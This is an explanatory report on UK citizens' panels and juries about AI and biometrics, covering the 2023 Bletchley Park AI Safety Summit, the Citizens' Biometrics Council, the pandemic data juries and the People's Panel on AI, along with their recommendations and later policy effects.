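# UK citizens' panels and juries on AI around the 2023 AI Safety Summit

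## What was the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and why did critics say the public was missing?

Citizens' panels and juries are small groups of ordinary people who learn about a public question, discuss it and report what they think should happen. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. In Britain, two organisations have convened such groups on artificial intelligence (AI) and the data it runs on. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London researches how data and AI affect people and society. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a powerful say in decisions about data and AI. Connected by Data's People's Panel on AI brought eleven randomly selected people to London in the week of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Campaigners, including Connected by Data,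 had criticised the summit for leaving the public out.

### Purpose, guests and results

The summit brought governments, AI companies and researchers together to discuss frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It identified two kinds of risk, which were misuse, such as an attacker using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people want to keep in line with human values and intentions.

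Officials planned for around 100 participants, but the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put the number at approximately 150. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list names organisations but not individuals. Besides the host, it lists 27 governments, 7 multilateral bodies such as the United Nations, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 entries under academia and civil society. Most of those 46 are universities, academies and research institutes, but a few are groups that campaign on harms from AI, such as the Algorithmic Justice League. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, had a place, but no trade union or group of ordinary citizens did.

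At the summit, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that frontier AI carries serious risks and that they would cooperate on studying them. The countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on those risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, ten countries and the EU planned to have new models tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release, working with companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. These testing arrangements were voluntary, and China was not a party to them.

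### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the event "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. American, European and international union federations signed, as did Amnesty International, Privacy International and Mozilla. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also listed two former government advisers among the signatories: Tabitha Goldstaub, who used to chair the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

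The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that civil society groups had only a selective and limited part in it. They were concerned about harms that were already happening, such as employers firing people by algorithm, lenders unfairly profiling applicants by postcode, and police forces using discredited methods to predict crime. They objected that the companies building frontier systems were also seeking to shape the rules. They asked that the communities most exposed to harm have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

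That is somewhat different from asking for the general public to be included. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software has a stake that a randomly chosen pensioner may lack, and a union can represent the worker without a lottery. The letter does not mention citizens' juries.

Critics made three separate complaints, about who was in the room, which risks were on the agenda, and how much influence the companies had. A summit could have addressed one of these without addressing the others. If the government had given half the seats to unions and community groups but kept the discussion to bioweapons and loss of control, affected people would have been present but unable to discuss their own concerns. A meeting of ministers and chief executives about hiring software would have had the agenda campaigners wanted, but the same attendees. If the government had excluded the companies and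 invited only scientists, company influence would have fallen, but the public would have had no more say.

The evidence for the three criticisms is uneven. On the agenda, the campaigners were only partly right. One of the four roundtables on risk dealt with effects on society, including elections, crime and inequality, and according to the official summary, participants across both days wanted present harms tackled as urgently as frontier ones. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) pointed to support for the critics from the US vice president, Kamala Harris, who urged attention to near-term risks in a speech in London that week. Still, the signatories said the summit's focus was misuse and loss of control.

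Company influence is harder to judge. Industry bodies made up only a third of the 120 guests on the list, though UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of them had their headquarters in the United States. Companies could also have influenced the choice of subject earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had objected months before that "frontier model" was a moving target which kept existing models out of regulators' view. Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, a position paper from the University of Southampton, thought it reasonable to suspect that major technology companies had strongly influenced the focus on long-term risks. The official documents do not establish who shaped the agenda.

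The complaint about the room has the best support, since anyone can check it against the guest list.

### The government's case

Ministers and officials defended the summit's design both before and after the letter. The UK government said the summit needed "a small and focused discussion" to reach its objectives. In a post that DIGIT quoted, Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the event, wrote that this meant "very tough choices about invitations". A conference of thousands would have had trouble agreeing on anything in two days, and Clifford's team had about ten weeks to organise the summit.

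The government focused the summit on frontier AI because of how severe its risks could be. Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk at that point, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did materialise. Officials insisted that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and the government's own plans for AI regulation could deal with those better. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in Washington on 13 November that none of those other efforts looked exclusively at the frontier, and that the summit supplied "the missing piece of the puzzle", according to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023).

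Donelan also rejected the charge that the summit was closed. The government had published its objectives beforehand and notes of the roundtables afterwards, and it had invited academics and civil society groups from every continent. According to the UK government's summary of its preparations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), 24 consultation events before the summit drew hundreds of people and organisations. Members of the public anywhere in the world could put questions to Clifford and Donelan online and watch the keynote speeches live.

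Hawes and Hall regretted the narrow guest list but defended the summit's long-term focus, because no other forum seemed about to take up those risks and they saw no obvious sign that the summit had held back work on nearer ones. They found the criticism about missing groups "more difficult to disagree with". The need to keep the summit small explains the short guest list, but not the mix of people on it. A meeting with places for 40 industry bodies could have included a union. The consultations reached businesses, charities, academics and think tanks. Some participants told the government that it also needed to hear the public's views, and suggested citizen engagement as a way to gather representative information. An online question session does not provide this, because it attracts people who already follow the subject.

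### What the guests thought

Some civil society guests were pleased with the summit. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and charities, chaired a roundtable on what national governments should do. In the Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Finlay praised the range of governments present and the contributions of civil society guests, but also remarked on "who is not in the room". Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution said the summit was a great opportunity to meet people from industry and academia and had widened Okolo's view of AI safety.

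Okolo also signed a joint statement with eleven other guests, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. They wrote in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing* that the organisers had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, so their own views were those of "a limited few". They wanted binding rules for present harms and warned against letting companies mark their own homework. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, used the same comparison after hearing companies describe their safety policies. She told reporters she would like unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. These criticisms are telling because they came from people who had themselves been included.

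Marietje Schaake of Stanford University went furthest towards the idea of a citizens' panel. She chaired the roundtable on risks to society and reported its conclusions at the closing session of the first day. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), she highlighted calls to include randomly selected citizens in the bodies that advise on AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) notes on the roundtables are vaguer. They say governments should seek "a wide cross section of citizens, including young people" for advisory boards and similar roles, but do not mention random selection. Connected by Data had an obvious interest in hearing its own method endorsed, but both accounts indicate that someone at the roundtable wanted members of the public in a standing advisory role. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, also said, from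 another roundtable, that decision-makers had to learn to hear the public as well as consult it.

### The AI Fringe

People without an invitation could attend the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events from 30 October to 3 November 2023. The main talks were at the British Library in London, with others in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, ran it, and AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) described it as completely independent of the summit. Its topics of work, inclusion, democracy and the everyday use of AI were much closer to those in the open letter.

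The AI Fringe was independent of the government but had industry partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and Workday. Its other partners included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, the Alan Turing Institute and several other research and campaigning bodies. The AI company Faculty was a founding partner and, like Google DeepMind, had a place at the Bletchley Park summit. In Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023), its co-founder Angie Ma presented the event as a response to the limits of the summit, where there could "only be so many people in the room". These partnerships do not show that companies steered the programme, which gave plenty of time to their critics.

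Donelan opened the AI Fringe and told the audience that events like it ensured that "the voices of broader society" came through. The Fringe did widen the debate considerably, but most speakers represented a company, charity, university or political party, and the audience was self-selected. People could attend a weekday panel on AI standards at the British Library only if they had heard about it, cared about it and were free to go. Many people affected by AI meet none of those conditions, and making such events more open does not bring them in.

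### Lotteries, juries and surveys

Sortition, or selection by lottery, is meant to deal with that problem. Organisers usually send invitations to a large number of randomly chosen households. People willing to take part reply with their age, sex, region and a few other details, and the organisers draw a final group from the replies that matches the population on those traits. Some self-selection remains, since people who reply may be more confident or curious than those who don't. Payment and help with childcare or travel reduce this difference.

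A mini-public is a group chosen in this way to learn about an issue, discuss it and reach conclusions. A citizens' jury is a mini-public of a dozen to a few dozen people that hears evidence and answers a set question. Some mini-publics are larger. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) describes the Belgian government's panel in early 2024, which had 60 members and met over three weekends. All mini-publics depend on deliberation, a structured discussion in which members weigh evidence and one another's reasons before settling on a view. A facilitator normally keeps talkative members from taking over, and expert witnesses answer questions.

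Unlike a citizens' jury, a survey of a large random sample can estimate how many people in the country hold an opinion. When opinion is evenly split, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of people asked. That is roughly 3 points either way for 1,000 people but 30 for eleven, so a vote of seven to four in a small jury is almost useless as an estimate of national opinion. A larger jury would not give a reliable estimate either, because by the end its members have spent days on the subject and no longer resemble people who did not take part.

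A jury can show what a mixed group of people concludes, and why, once it has had time with the evidence. Survey respondents answer quickly, and when the technology is unfamiliar, many may be giving an opinion they formed a few seconds earlier. At a discussion written up by Connected by Data (2024), Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that surveys capture the attitudes of large numbers of people, while deliberation suits questions where people have to weigh one option against another. Reeve added that attitudes to AI change with the use in question. Someone may welcome software that reads cancer scans but object to similar software that sorts job applications. A survey can record both answers, but researchers need a conversation to find out which uses that person would accept and whether they would change their mind after an hour's argument with someone who disagreed.

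## What did the Citizens' Biometrics Council and the pandemic data juries conclude?

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed about 4,000 adults on facial recognition. It then convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a mini-public that met during 2020, to find out which uses people would accept. Biometric technologies identify or classify people by bodily or behavioural traits, so the Council discussed fingerprints and voices as well as faces. In July 2021 the institute held two citizens' juries on the data systems Britain was using against COVID-19. The Council and the juries finished more than two years before the AI Safety Summit, so there has been time to see what became of their advice.

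### How the Council worked

The institute wanted 60 members, half from around Bristol and half from around Manchester, so that Londoners would not dominate. Peppin (2021) explained in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* that a market research agency recruited members by quota rather than by lottery. The quotas covered gender, age, ethnicity, disability, type of work and several other traits, including attitudes to the use of data. The organisers included extra people from groups that biometric systems are more likely to harm. Quotas can produce a group as varied as a lottery does, but the agency decides whom to approach, and outsiders cannot tell how many people refused. Some members withdrew because of the pandemic, and the organisers found a few replacements, which left 50 members. The organisers paid them for each workshop.

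The Bristol and Manchester groups were each due to meet over three weekends between February and April 2020. When the first lockdown began, the Bristol group had met twice and the Manchester group once. The institute suspended the workshops, initially hoping to resume in person, and restarted them on Zoom in September, in sessions of two hours or less. Both groups finished in October. Members could no longer sketch ideas together on paper, but some were more comfortable speaking from home, and it was easier to get experts for a short session. The institute counts 60 hours of workshops. This is probably the total for both groups, since the original timetable would have given each group 36 hours.

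Three smaller Community Voices groups met separately, one for people from ethnic minorities, one for LGBTQI+ people and one for disabled people. The institute recruited seven to twelve members for each group through charities and community groups. Each group held a session of about two hours before the main workshops to suggest what the Council should consider, and met again afterwards to comment on its findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council. Even so, LGBTQI+ participants felt that Council members had talked much more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people. Peppin thought this might be partly because the Black Lives Matter protests were in the news at the time.

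Fourteen experts spoke to the Council. They included a Metropolitan Police strategist, staff of two technology companies, academics, regulators and a campaigner from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group. An oversight group of seven advised on the topics, the evidence and the balance of the programme. Three of the seven also gave evidence. They came from the Metropolitan Police, the digital identity company Yoti and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

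### What members recommended

The Council had to say what is or isn't OK in the use of biometric technologies. Its members made 30 recommendations, which the institute grouped into three themes.

Members' first theme was new legislation to set limits on private companies as well as the police. One recommendation was for a Biometrics Act that Parliament would review every year. Penalties could include prison, and every company handling biometric data would need a "Biometrics Officer". Another recommendation was to hold off any large-scale rollout of the technology until the law was in place.

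The second theme was an independent body to enforce the rules. Members had heard that too many regulators shared the job. Some wanted a single organisation to issue licences after checking what data applicants meant to collect, why, and how they would store it. They cited the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and can fine them heavily, as a regulator with "teeth". Several recommendations also called for members of the public to help write the law or oversee its use.

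Under the third theme, minimum standards, members asked that a gym or bank delete customers' biometric data when they leave, that companies not share such data with each other, and that developers remove racial bias before anyone uses a system. They generally wanted commercial uses to be opt-in, but accepted that the police could not offer the same choice because criminals would opt out.

Members drafted these recommendations in small groups at the final workshop, and the institute published them with light edits, without seeking agreement from the whole Council. The groups differed on accuracy, for example. One wanted 99 per cent accuracy for police uses and at least 95 per cent for other uses, while another wanted 100 per cent because of the harm a mistake can do to an individual.

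The two demands lead to very different policies. If a system correctly ignores 99 per cent of the people who are not on a police watchlist, and cameras scan 50,000 such people in a day, it will wrongly flag 500 of them. A force could therefore meet the first standard and still stop many innocent people. The second standard would in practice be a ban, because no biometric system is free of error. Neither group specified which errors it meant. A system can match the wrong person or miss the right one, and adjusting it to make fewer mistakes of one kind usually produces more of the other. Experts had explained both kinds of error to members, but a single percentage does not distinguish them.

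Members also disagreed about cameras in public places. In one recommendation, members accepted their use on crowds outside a railway station. In another, members rejected any biometric technology not based on informed consent, which a camera operator cannot get from everyone who walks past. The Council therefore cannot be said to have wanted a particular rule on accuracy or consent. There is better evidence that it supported new law and a stronger regulator, because those demands recur in many of the statements. But the members did not vote, so nobody knows how many of the 50 agreed with each one.

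### The pandemic data juries

The institute had already worked on juries about health data in 2019–20 with Understanding Patient Data, a group concerned with how organisations use health records. The 54 jurors considered who should have access to NHS data and on what terms.

The juries of July 2021 were part of a research project on public trust led by the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law. A research agency recruited 25 people for each jury to reflect the UK's mix of age, gender, ethnicity and region, with extra places for people clinically vulnerable to COVID-19. Each jury met on Zoom for two and a half hours a day from Monday to Thursday. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022), the jurors were asked what constitutes good governance of data-driven technologies and which uses of them are proportionate during pandemics.

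Both juries examined vaccine passports, with one speaker in favour and one against. Some jurors thought passports would bring a quicker return to normal life. Many others worried that passports discriminated by design, for instance against people whose doctors had advised against vaccination. The first jury also looked at QCovid, an algorithm that estimated how vulnerable a patient was to the virus and had added 1.7 million people to the list of those advised to shield. Jurors mostly approved of it, provided clinicians could use their own judgement and nobody used the scores outside health care.

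The second jury considered a scheme to collect patient records from GP surgeries in England in a central system for research and planning. Jurors saw large benefits for medicine, but they did not trust the government to run the scheme and suspected that companies would profit from it. Some were angry about its abbreviation, GPDPR, which they thought people would confuse with the data protection law GDPR. Ministers had already delayed the scheme in June, so the jury did not cause the delay.

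The institute drew seven principles from the discussions:

- transparency and clear communication
- accountability
- equity, inclusiveness and non-discrimination
- protection of personal freedoms
- proportionate and time-limited uses
- emergency preparedness
- trustworthiness

The institute's researchers compiled this list afterwards from transcripts and notes, combining what jurors said with ideas from an expert's presentation. The jurors did not draft or vote on it.

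The three red lines are closer to the jurors' own work, since the jurors discussed them on the last day. The first is that technologies should not create a two-tiered society. The second is that measures people accept only because of an emergency should not outlast it. The third is that nobody should use technology to surveil, influence, profile or predict the behaviour of individuals. This third line is hard to reconcile with what some jurors had said about vaccine passports. One of the benefits they mentioned most often was that passports might encourage people to get vaccinated, which would influence their behaviour. The institute qualified the line by explaining that jurors objected to influence for an illegitimate purpose, but this does not settle who decides what is legitimate.

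Jurors also recommended an independent body in which members of the public would sit with experts and decision-makers to hold these technologies to account. One juror imagined "a democratic parliament of technology". Five officials from the NHS's technology unit, the Scottish Government and the statistics regulator attended the final sessions to hear the jurors' comments.

### How far the organisers shaped the answers

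In 2019, before the Council met, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition until the legal and ethical conditions for its use were in place. *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology*, which it published that September, said the law needed review. The institute then chose the Council's subject, prepared the evidence, invited the speakers and wrote the report. The members called for new law and no large-scale use without it, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether they had simply adopted the organisers' opinion.

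As precautions, the Ada Lovelace Institute had an outside firm, Hopkins Van Mil, run the discussions and had members hear the case for facial recognition from people who used or sold it. Another firm, Ursus Consulting, observed the workshops to evaluate them, but Peppin's report did not include its findings. According to the institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), members devised the Council's question themselves. The recommendations appeared in the members' own words, so readers can check them against the institute's summary.

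Members sometimes disagreed with the institute too. Peppin reported that they thought the problem needed more than sweeping bans. Many wanted a single independent regulator, but Peppin argued that a new body might add to the confusion and that strengthening an existing one would be more practical.

These precautions are a good answer to the charge that the institute biased the programme, but they help less if nearly all the speakers, from every side, started from the same assumption. The ICO and the two commissioners then responsible for biometrics and surveillance cameras had all said publicly that the law was out of date, and four of the fourteen speakers came from those offices. One member remarked that everyone they had heard from, "without fail", had said the matter needed sorting out. The Council's conclusions therefore show that a varied group of people found the experts' case for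 legislation convincing, but they are weak evidence that the group would have reached the same view unprompted. That isn't necessarily a fault in the programme, because if police, campaigners and regulators all think the law is unclear, a balanced set of speakers will say so.

The institute could have tested the effect of the speakers and briefing material by varying either between two groups. The Bristol and Manchester groups met separately and raised much the same themes, but they followed the same programme, so their agreement does not show whether the programme influenced their views.

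Expert influence is easier to see in the pandemic juries. Claudia Pagliari of the University of Edinburgh guided the jurors' discussion with a "wheel of good governance" that listed eight qualities. Three of the institute's seven principles, on transparency, accountability and equity, closely match qualities on the wheel, as does the idea of public participation. The jurors' recommendation of an independent body is therefore weaker evidence of how strongly the need was felt than the institute claimed. The institute reasoned that nobody had told the jurors about its similar proposal from 2020, but they had seen "participatory" on a list of what good governance requires. The jurors' resentment at officials who broke lockdown rules seems much more their own. They said it made them less willing to comply, and it recurs in their comments on accountability and trust.

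### What the data regulator did with the advice

The clearest evidence that the Council had any influence comes from the ICO. While drafting guidance for organisations that use biometric data, ICO staff considered whether and how they could take account of the 2021 recommendations. In November 2022, the ICO and the institute brought back 30 of the 50 members to comment on the ICO's proposals. Thirty-two had volunteered within 48 hours. The 30 met online three times, for a little over five hours in total, and received £130 each.

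Members were pleased that the proposals dealt with bias, consent and transparency, and many found the ICO's work reassuring. But they had serious doubts about enforcement. Some thought a very large company would treat a fine of several million pounds as an ordinary business cost. Others asked how the ICO would find out which firms were using biometrics, and suggested a public register or licensing, as the Council had in 2020. When the organisers asked whether binding rules or advisory guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 members chose rules, though the ICO was offering guidance and had no power to change the law.

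The ICO published its draft in August 2023, on the same day as the institute's account of the workshops. The ICO said the discussions had "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". Most mini-publics do not get such an acknowledgement from the body they advise, but this one does not identify a passage that the ICO added or removed because of what members said. The ICO also contributed to the institute's account, and the members who came back may have been those who already thought the process worthwhile.

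The ICO had been involved from much earlier. One of its officials sat on the Council's oversight group and spoke to members in 2020. Officials joined the audience for the pandemic juries only at the end.

### Facial recognition law in late 2026

The Council's effect on legislation is harder to establish. Its recommendations agree with those of the Ryder Review, an independent legal study led by the barrister Matthew Ryder, which found in 2022 that the law on public bodies' use of biometric data was "not fit for purpose". But the institute had commissioned that review in 2019, before the Council first met, and the two ran in parallel. In its 2022 report *Countermeasures*, the institute used both, along with its survey, to argue for new legislation. It proposed a legal framework again in 2025, in *An Eye on the Future*.

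The government asked for views on a new law that December. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2025) admitted that the existing rules were a patchwork. A Croydon resident who wanted to understand why the police could scan faces on the local high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and the local force's own documents. The paper welcomed three recent reports by name, including the Ryder Review and *An Eye on the Future*, which shows that the institute's work reached the people drafting the policy. The Council was part of the evidence behind that work, but its own report was not among the three.

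The government had other reasons to act. In August 2020, while the Council's workshops were on hold, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully and found fundamental deficiencies in the legal framework. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, also wrote that using the technology "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific law, a reason that Council members might not have liked.

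Ministers announced their plans on 4 November 2026. They intend to introduce a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies, overseen by a new independent body, according to the Home Office's consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Its introduction cites a survey of 3,920 adults and a public dialogue with under-represented groups as evidence of public opinion, both separate from the Council.

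Much of the plan resembles what members wanted in 2020. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, promised independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and separate legal codes for the police and for businesses. In extreme cases, the new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. This would give the watchdog some of the "teeth" members had asked for. The announcement did not mention licences, prison sentences or places for the public on the watchdog.

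None of this is law yet. On 17 November, William Webster, who holds the combined post of biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, was still waiting for ministers to bring the Police Reform Bill to Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but asked how the government would define necessary and proportionate use, how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Members had asked the ICO much the same question about resources four years earlier. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that MPs would examine police technology, including live facial recognition.

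Meanwhile, police use has grown. By December 2025, ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The Home Office has since spent £11 million to triple the number of vans equipped for it. In London, 100 officers are trying out handheld devices that can check people's faces in the street, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that these allow intrusive scans without consent. A six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests. But the Council recommended that large-scale use wait for legislation, and the government has expanded use without waiting for it.

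## How did the People's Panel on AI work, and what did it ask for?

Connected by Data called the People's Panel a "deliberative review", its term for a mini-public that observes an event or policy process, questions the people involved and reports its verdict. Although no public body had asked for its advice, the panel reviewed the AI Fringe, which its members attended, and the summit, which they had to follow from London.

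### How the organisers chose the members

Connected by Data had six weeks to design and run the panel. The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for mini-publics by lottery, sent details to people who had already signed up as potential participants. More than 490 were interested. Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that the foundation then drew twelve of them in a lottery balanced on chosen traits.

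Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, listed seven such traits: age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, whether people lived in town or country, and how deprived their area was. The members were aged between 22 and 70. Some could explain how AI worked, while others had never thought about it. They all lived in England, although the summit was a UK government event.

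The group's makeup also differed slightly from that of England's population. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), based on a talk by Davies, explains that the organisers set a higher target for ethnic minorities and ended up with a higher one for retired people, who were free to come to London at short notice. Twelve people joined a two-hour introduction on Zoom on 25 October, but only eleven took part in the week itself.

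The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, was the main funder. Two Cambridge bodies also contributed: the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public (KCESP) and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. The Ada Lovelace Institute supported the project and paid for its evaluation. According to Connected by Data, the advisory group included people from the institute, KCESP and Milltown Partners, the consultancy that ran the AI Fringe. Hopkins Van Mil, which had run the Council's discussions, also facilitated the panel.

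### Four days in London

Members arrived on Tuesday 31 October and began with the AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, food delivery and social media. In the afternoon they went to the British Library to hear Nick Clegg of Meta and a discussion of why AI safety mattered. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation then helped them reflect on the day. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, wrote that learning about particular technologies might lead members to trust some more and others less. He saw this as a reason to doubt that a publicity campaign could fix public mistrust.

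On Wednesday, as the summit opened, members tried generative AI tools. Many were surprised when ChatGPT, whose training data ended in January 2022, named Boris Johnson as prime minister. They also talked one to one with scientists at KCESP's Hopes and Fears Lab about AI in health, work and education. At an AI Fringe session on public voice, they asked the speakers, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" They thought the discussion should start from what is good for society. That evening, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023), they drew up questions that could serve as a starting point, such as how people want to work and whether we need school.

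Thursday was the only day with much material from the summit. Members watched recordings of the closing session of the summit's first day, in which the roundtable chairs reported their conclusions, so they saw only summaries of the discussions. They then questioned four experts about who should do what in governing AI. One was Katie Arthur from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the others came from a philanthropic organisation, a research programme and an institute on the future of work.

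Panel members ended the day by writing a "postcard from the future", describing life in 2028 if AI had gone well. Connected by Data published the results, which included individualised education, progress in cancer research, cheaper transport, higher crop yields and less time in front of screens. Members also imagined laws on harmful content with "serious consequences if broken". The exercise gives a good idea of what they hoped for, but they did not have to choose between these benefits or say what risks they would accept to get them.

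Members spent Friday morning reviewing the two events and drafting recommendations. At 13:30 they presented their work to an audience in the room and online that included people from Google, Mozilla, techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### The seven recommendations

Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, set out what the members wanted:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south in regulatory cooperation.
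2. A system of AI governance in the UK with citizens at the heart of decisions, using evidence from roundtables of researchers, ethicists, civil society and industry.
3. Awareness-raising about AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training for everyone who needs it, possibly from a "tax pot" that employers pay into.
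5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the People's Panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

The global body would go well beyond the cooperation promised in the Bletchley Declaration and would give citizens a place beside governments. Members did not say what powers it would have or how to pick a manageable number of citizens from the whole world.

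For the UK, members proposed that citizens make decisions with the government, after the roundtables had supplied evidence. Normally, experts advise and ministers decide. On facial recognition in shops, for instance, a citizens' panel could hear from retailers, police and campaigners, then settle a draft rule with ministers. The proposal does not cover what happens if the citizens and the minister disagree.

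Members justified this role by comparing themselves with jurors, whom the state already trusts with life-changing decisions. A court has to act on a jury's verdict, but Connected by Data, which organised the panel, was less ambitious than the members. It wrote that deliberative reviews might not make the public decision-makers, but would give policymakers their "voices and perspectives".

One guest at the presentation praised the training recommendation as specific and tangible. It is one of the few that a finance ministry could start work on, though someone would have to decide which employers pay. If all employers pay, a café would help fund retraining for staff whom a bank has replaced with software. Charging only the firms that cut jobs because of AI would give them a reason to blame the cuts on something else.

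The most original idea is the flight recorder, which the AI Fringe partners' report of February 2024 describes as a tamper-proof record of private activity that investigators could open when that was in the public interest. A lender, for example, might keep a sealed log of each application, the version of the model that assessed it and the result. A regulator could read the log after a scandal without revealing it to the lender's competitors. But harm from AI can be harder to notice than a plane crash. If hiring software ranks older applicants slightly too low, no single rejection stands out, and nobody may think to open the recorder. Regulators would probably also need to inspect samples routinely.

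The request to keep the panel going was clear, and most members were willing to carry on. The awareness campaign is less definite because members named no organisation to run it and no budget. The call for inclusive collaboration is too general to act on, since a government or any AI company could claim to be following it already. The call for transparency at all times would also be too general without the flight recorder.

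The seven recommendations also omit legislation and penalties, which members apparently felt strongly about. In the panel's chapter of the AI Fringe report, Connected by Data wrote that members wanted binding law with penalties and asked why the UK was not doing more when the European Union was legislating. One member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

### Red lines and the verdict on the summit

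Members also discussed red lines that AI should not cross. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, summarised them as follows:

- AI should not increase inequality or division in society.
- Nobody should use it for profiling that undermines equality.
- Nobody should use it to abuse personal data.
- It should not replace human contact where that is best for society, or take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors.

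The line about courts is the clearest, since Parliament could forbid a court to let software decide a case. The line about inequality is much harder to apply. A good AI tutor that only some families can afford would widen the gap between pupils, but members probably would not have wanted to ban it, since they had put individualised education on their postcard. In the AI Fringe report, Connected by Data added that social media platforms already often risked crossing these lines.

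The panel's verdict covered both the AI Fringe and the summit. Members were glad to hear about creative industries, education, jobs, elections and the need for regulation. They welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that safety matters, and comparisons with the safety systems of the nuclear and airline industries. They also appreciated hearing that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea.

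Panel members wanted to hear more about climate change, the power that technologists hold, and how citizens could be involved. They also wanted to hear more about both the harms AI was already doing, particularly through social media, and practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. People in the debate often treat these last two subjects as competing priorities. The campaigners' open letter had concentrated on present harms, and the government on frontier risks.

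Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, told the members that their presentation was the most important event of the week for him. He said some of their points were already part of the debate, and that the crucial one was the need to involve people. Davies asked the audience which recommendations they could commit to championing, though nobody had to answer.

### Can lay people judge frontier AI?

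Janet Wiegold, one of the members, recalled someone telling them during the week that they did not know the technology and that ordinary citizens could not understand it. Companies expressed a milder doubt in the industry chapter of the AI Fringe report, which Faculty edited, writing that existential risks were important but "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". They wanted the government to prioritise people's concerns about present-day AI while still making provision for existential risks. But they also called for wider public involvement.

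Their argument, though, is about the public's influence, not its competence. The public has little influence over frontier AI partly because no institution gives it any. If a law required a citizens' panel to approve the riskiest models, the public would gain influence immediately, without knowing any more computer science. The panel's request to hear more about weapons of mass destruction shows that at least some members thought these risks were their business, but not whether they could judge them well.

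Connected by Data conceded that the public may not immediately understand how developers code an algorithm, but argued that people can quickly grasp how a system affects their lives. It added that they tend to ask what society wants, while experts ask what AI could do. Helena Hollis, a researcher there, similarly argued in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* that only certain people can say what AI can do, but anyone can say what sort of life we want and how AI could support it.

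*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, gives much the same reply to the objection that citizens lack expertise: residents do not have to set the technical parameters. Tennison and Davies went further, writing that the people affected by a technology, not those who sell it, should have the moral authority to make ethical decisions about its use.

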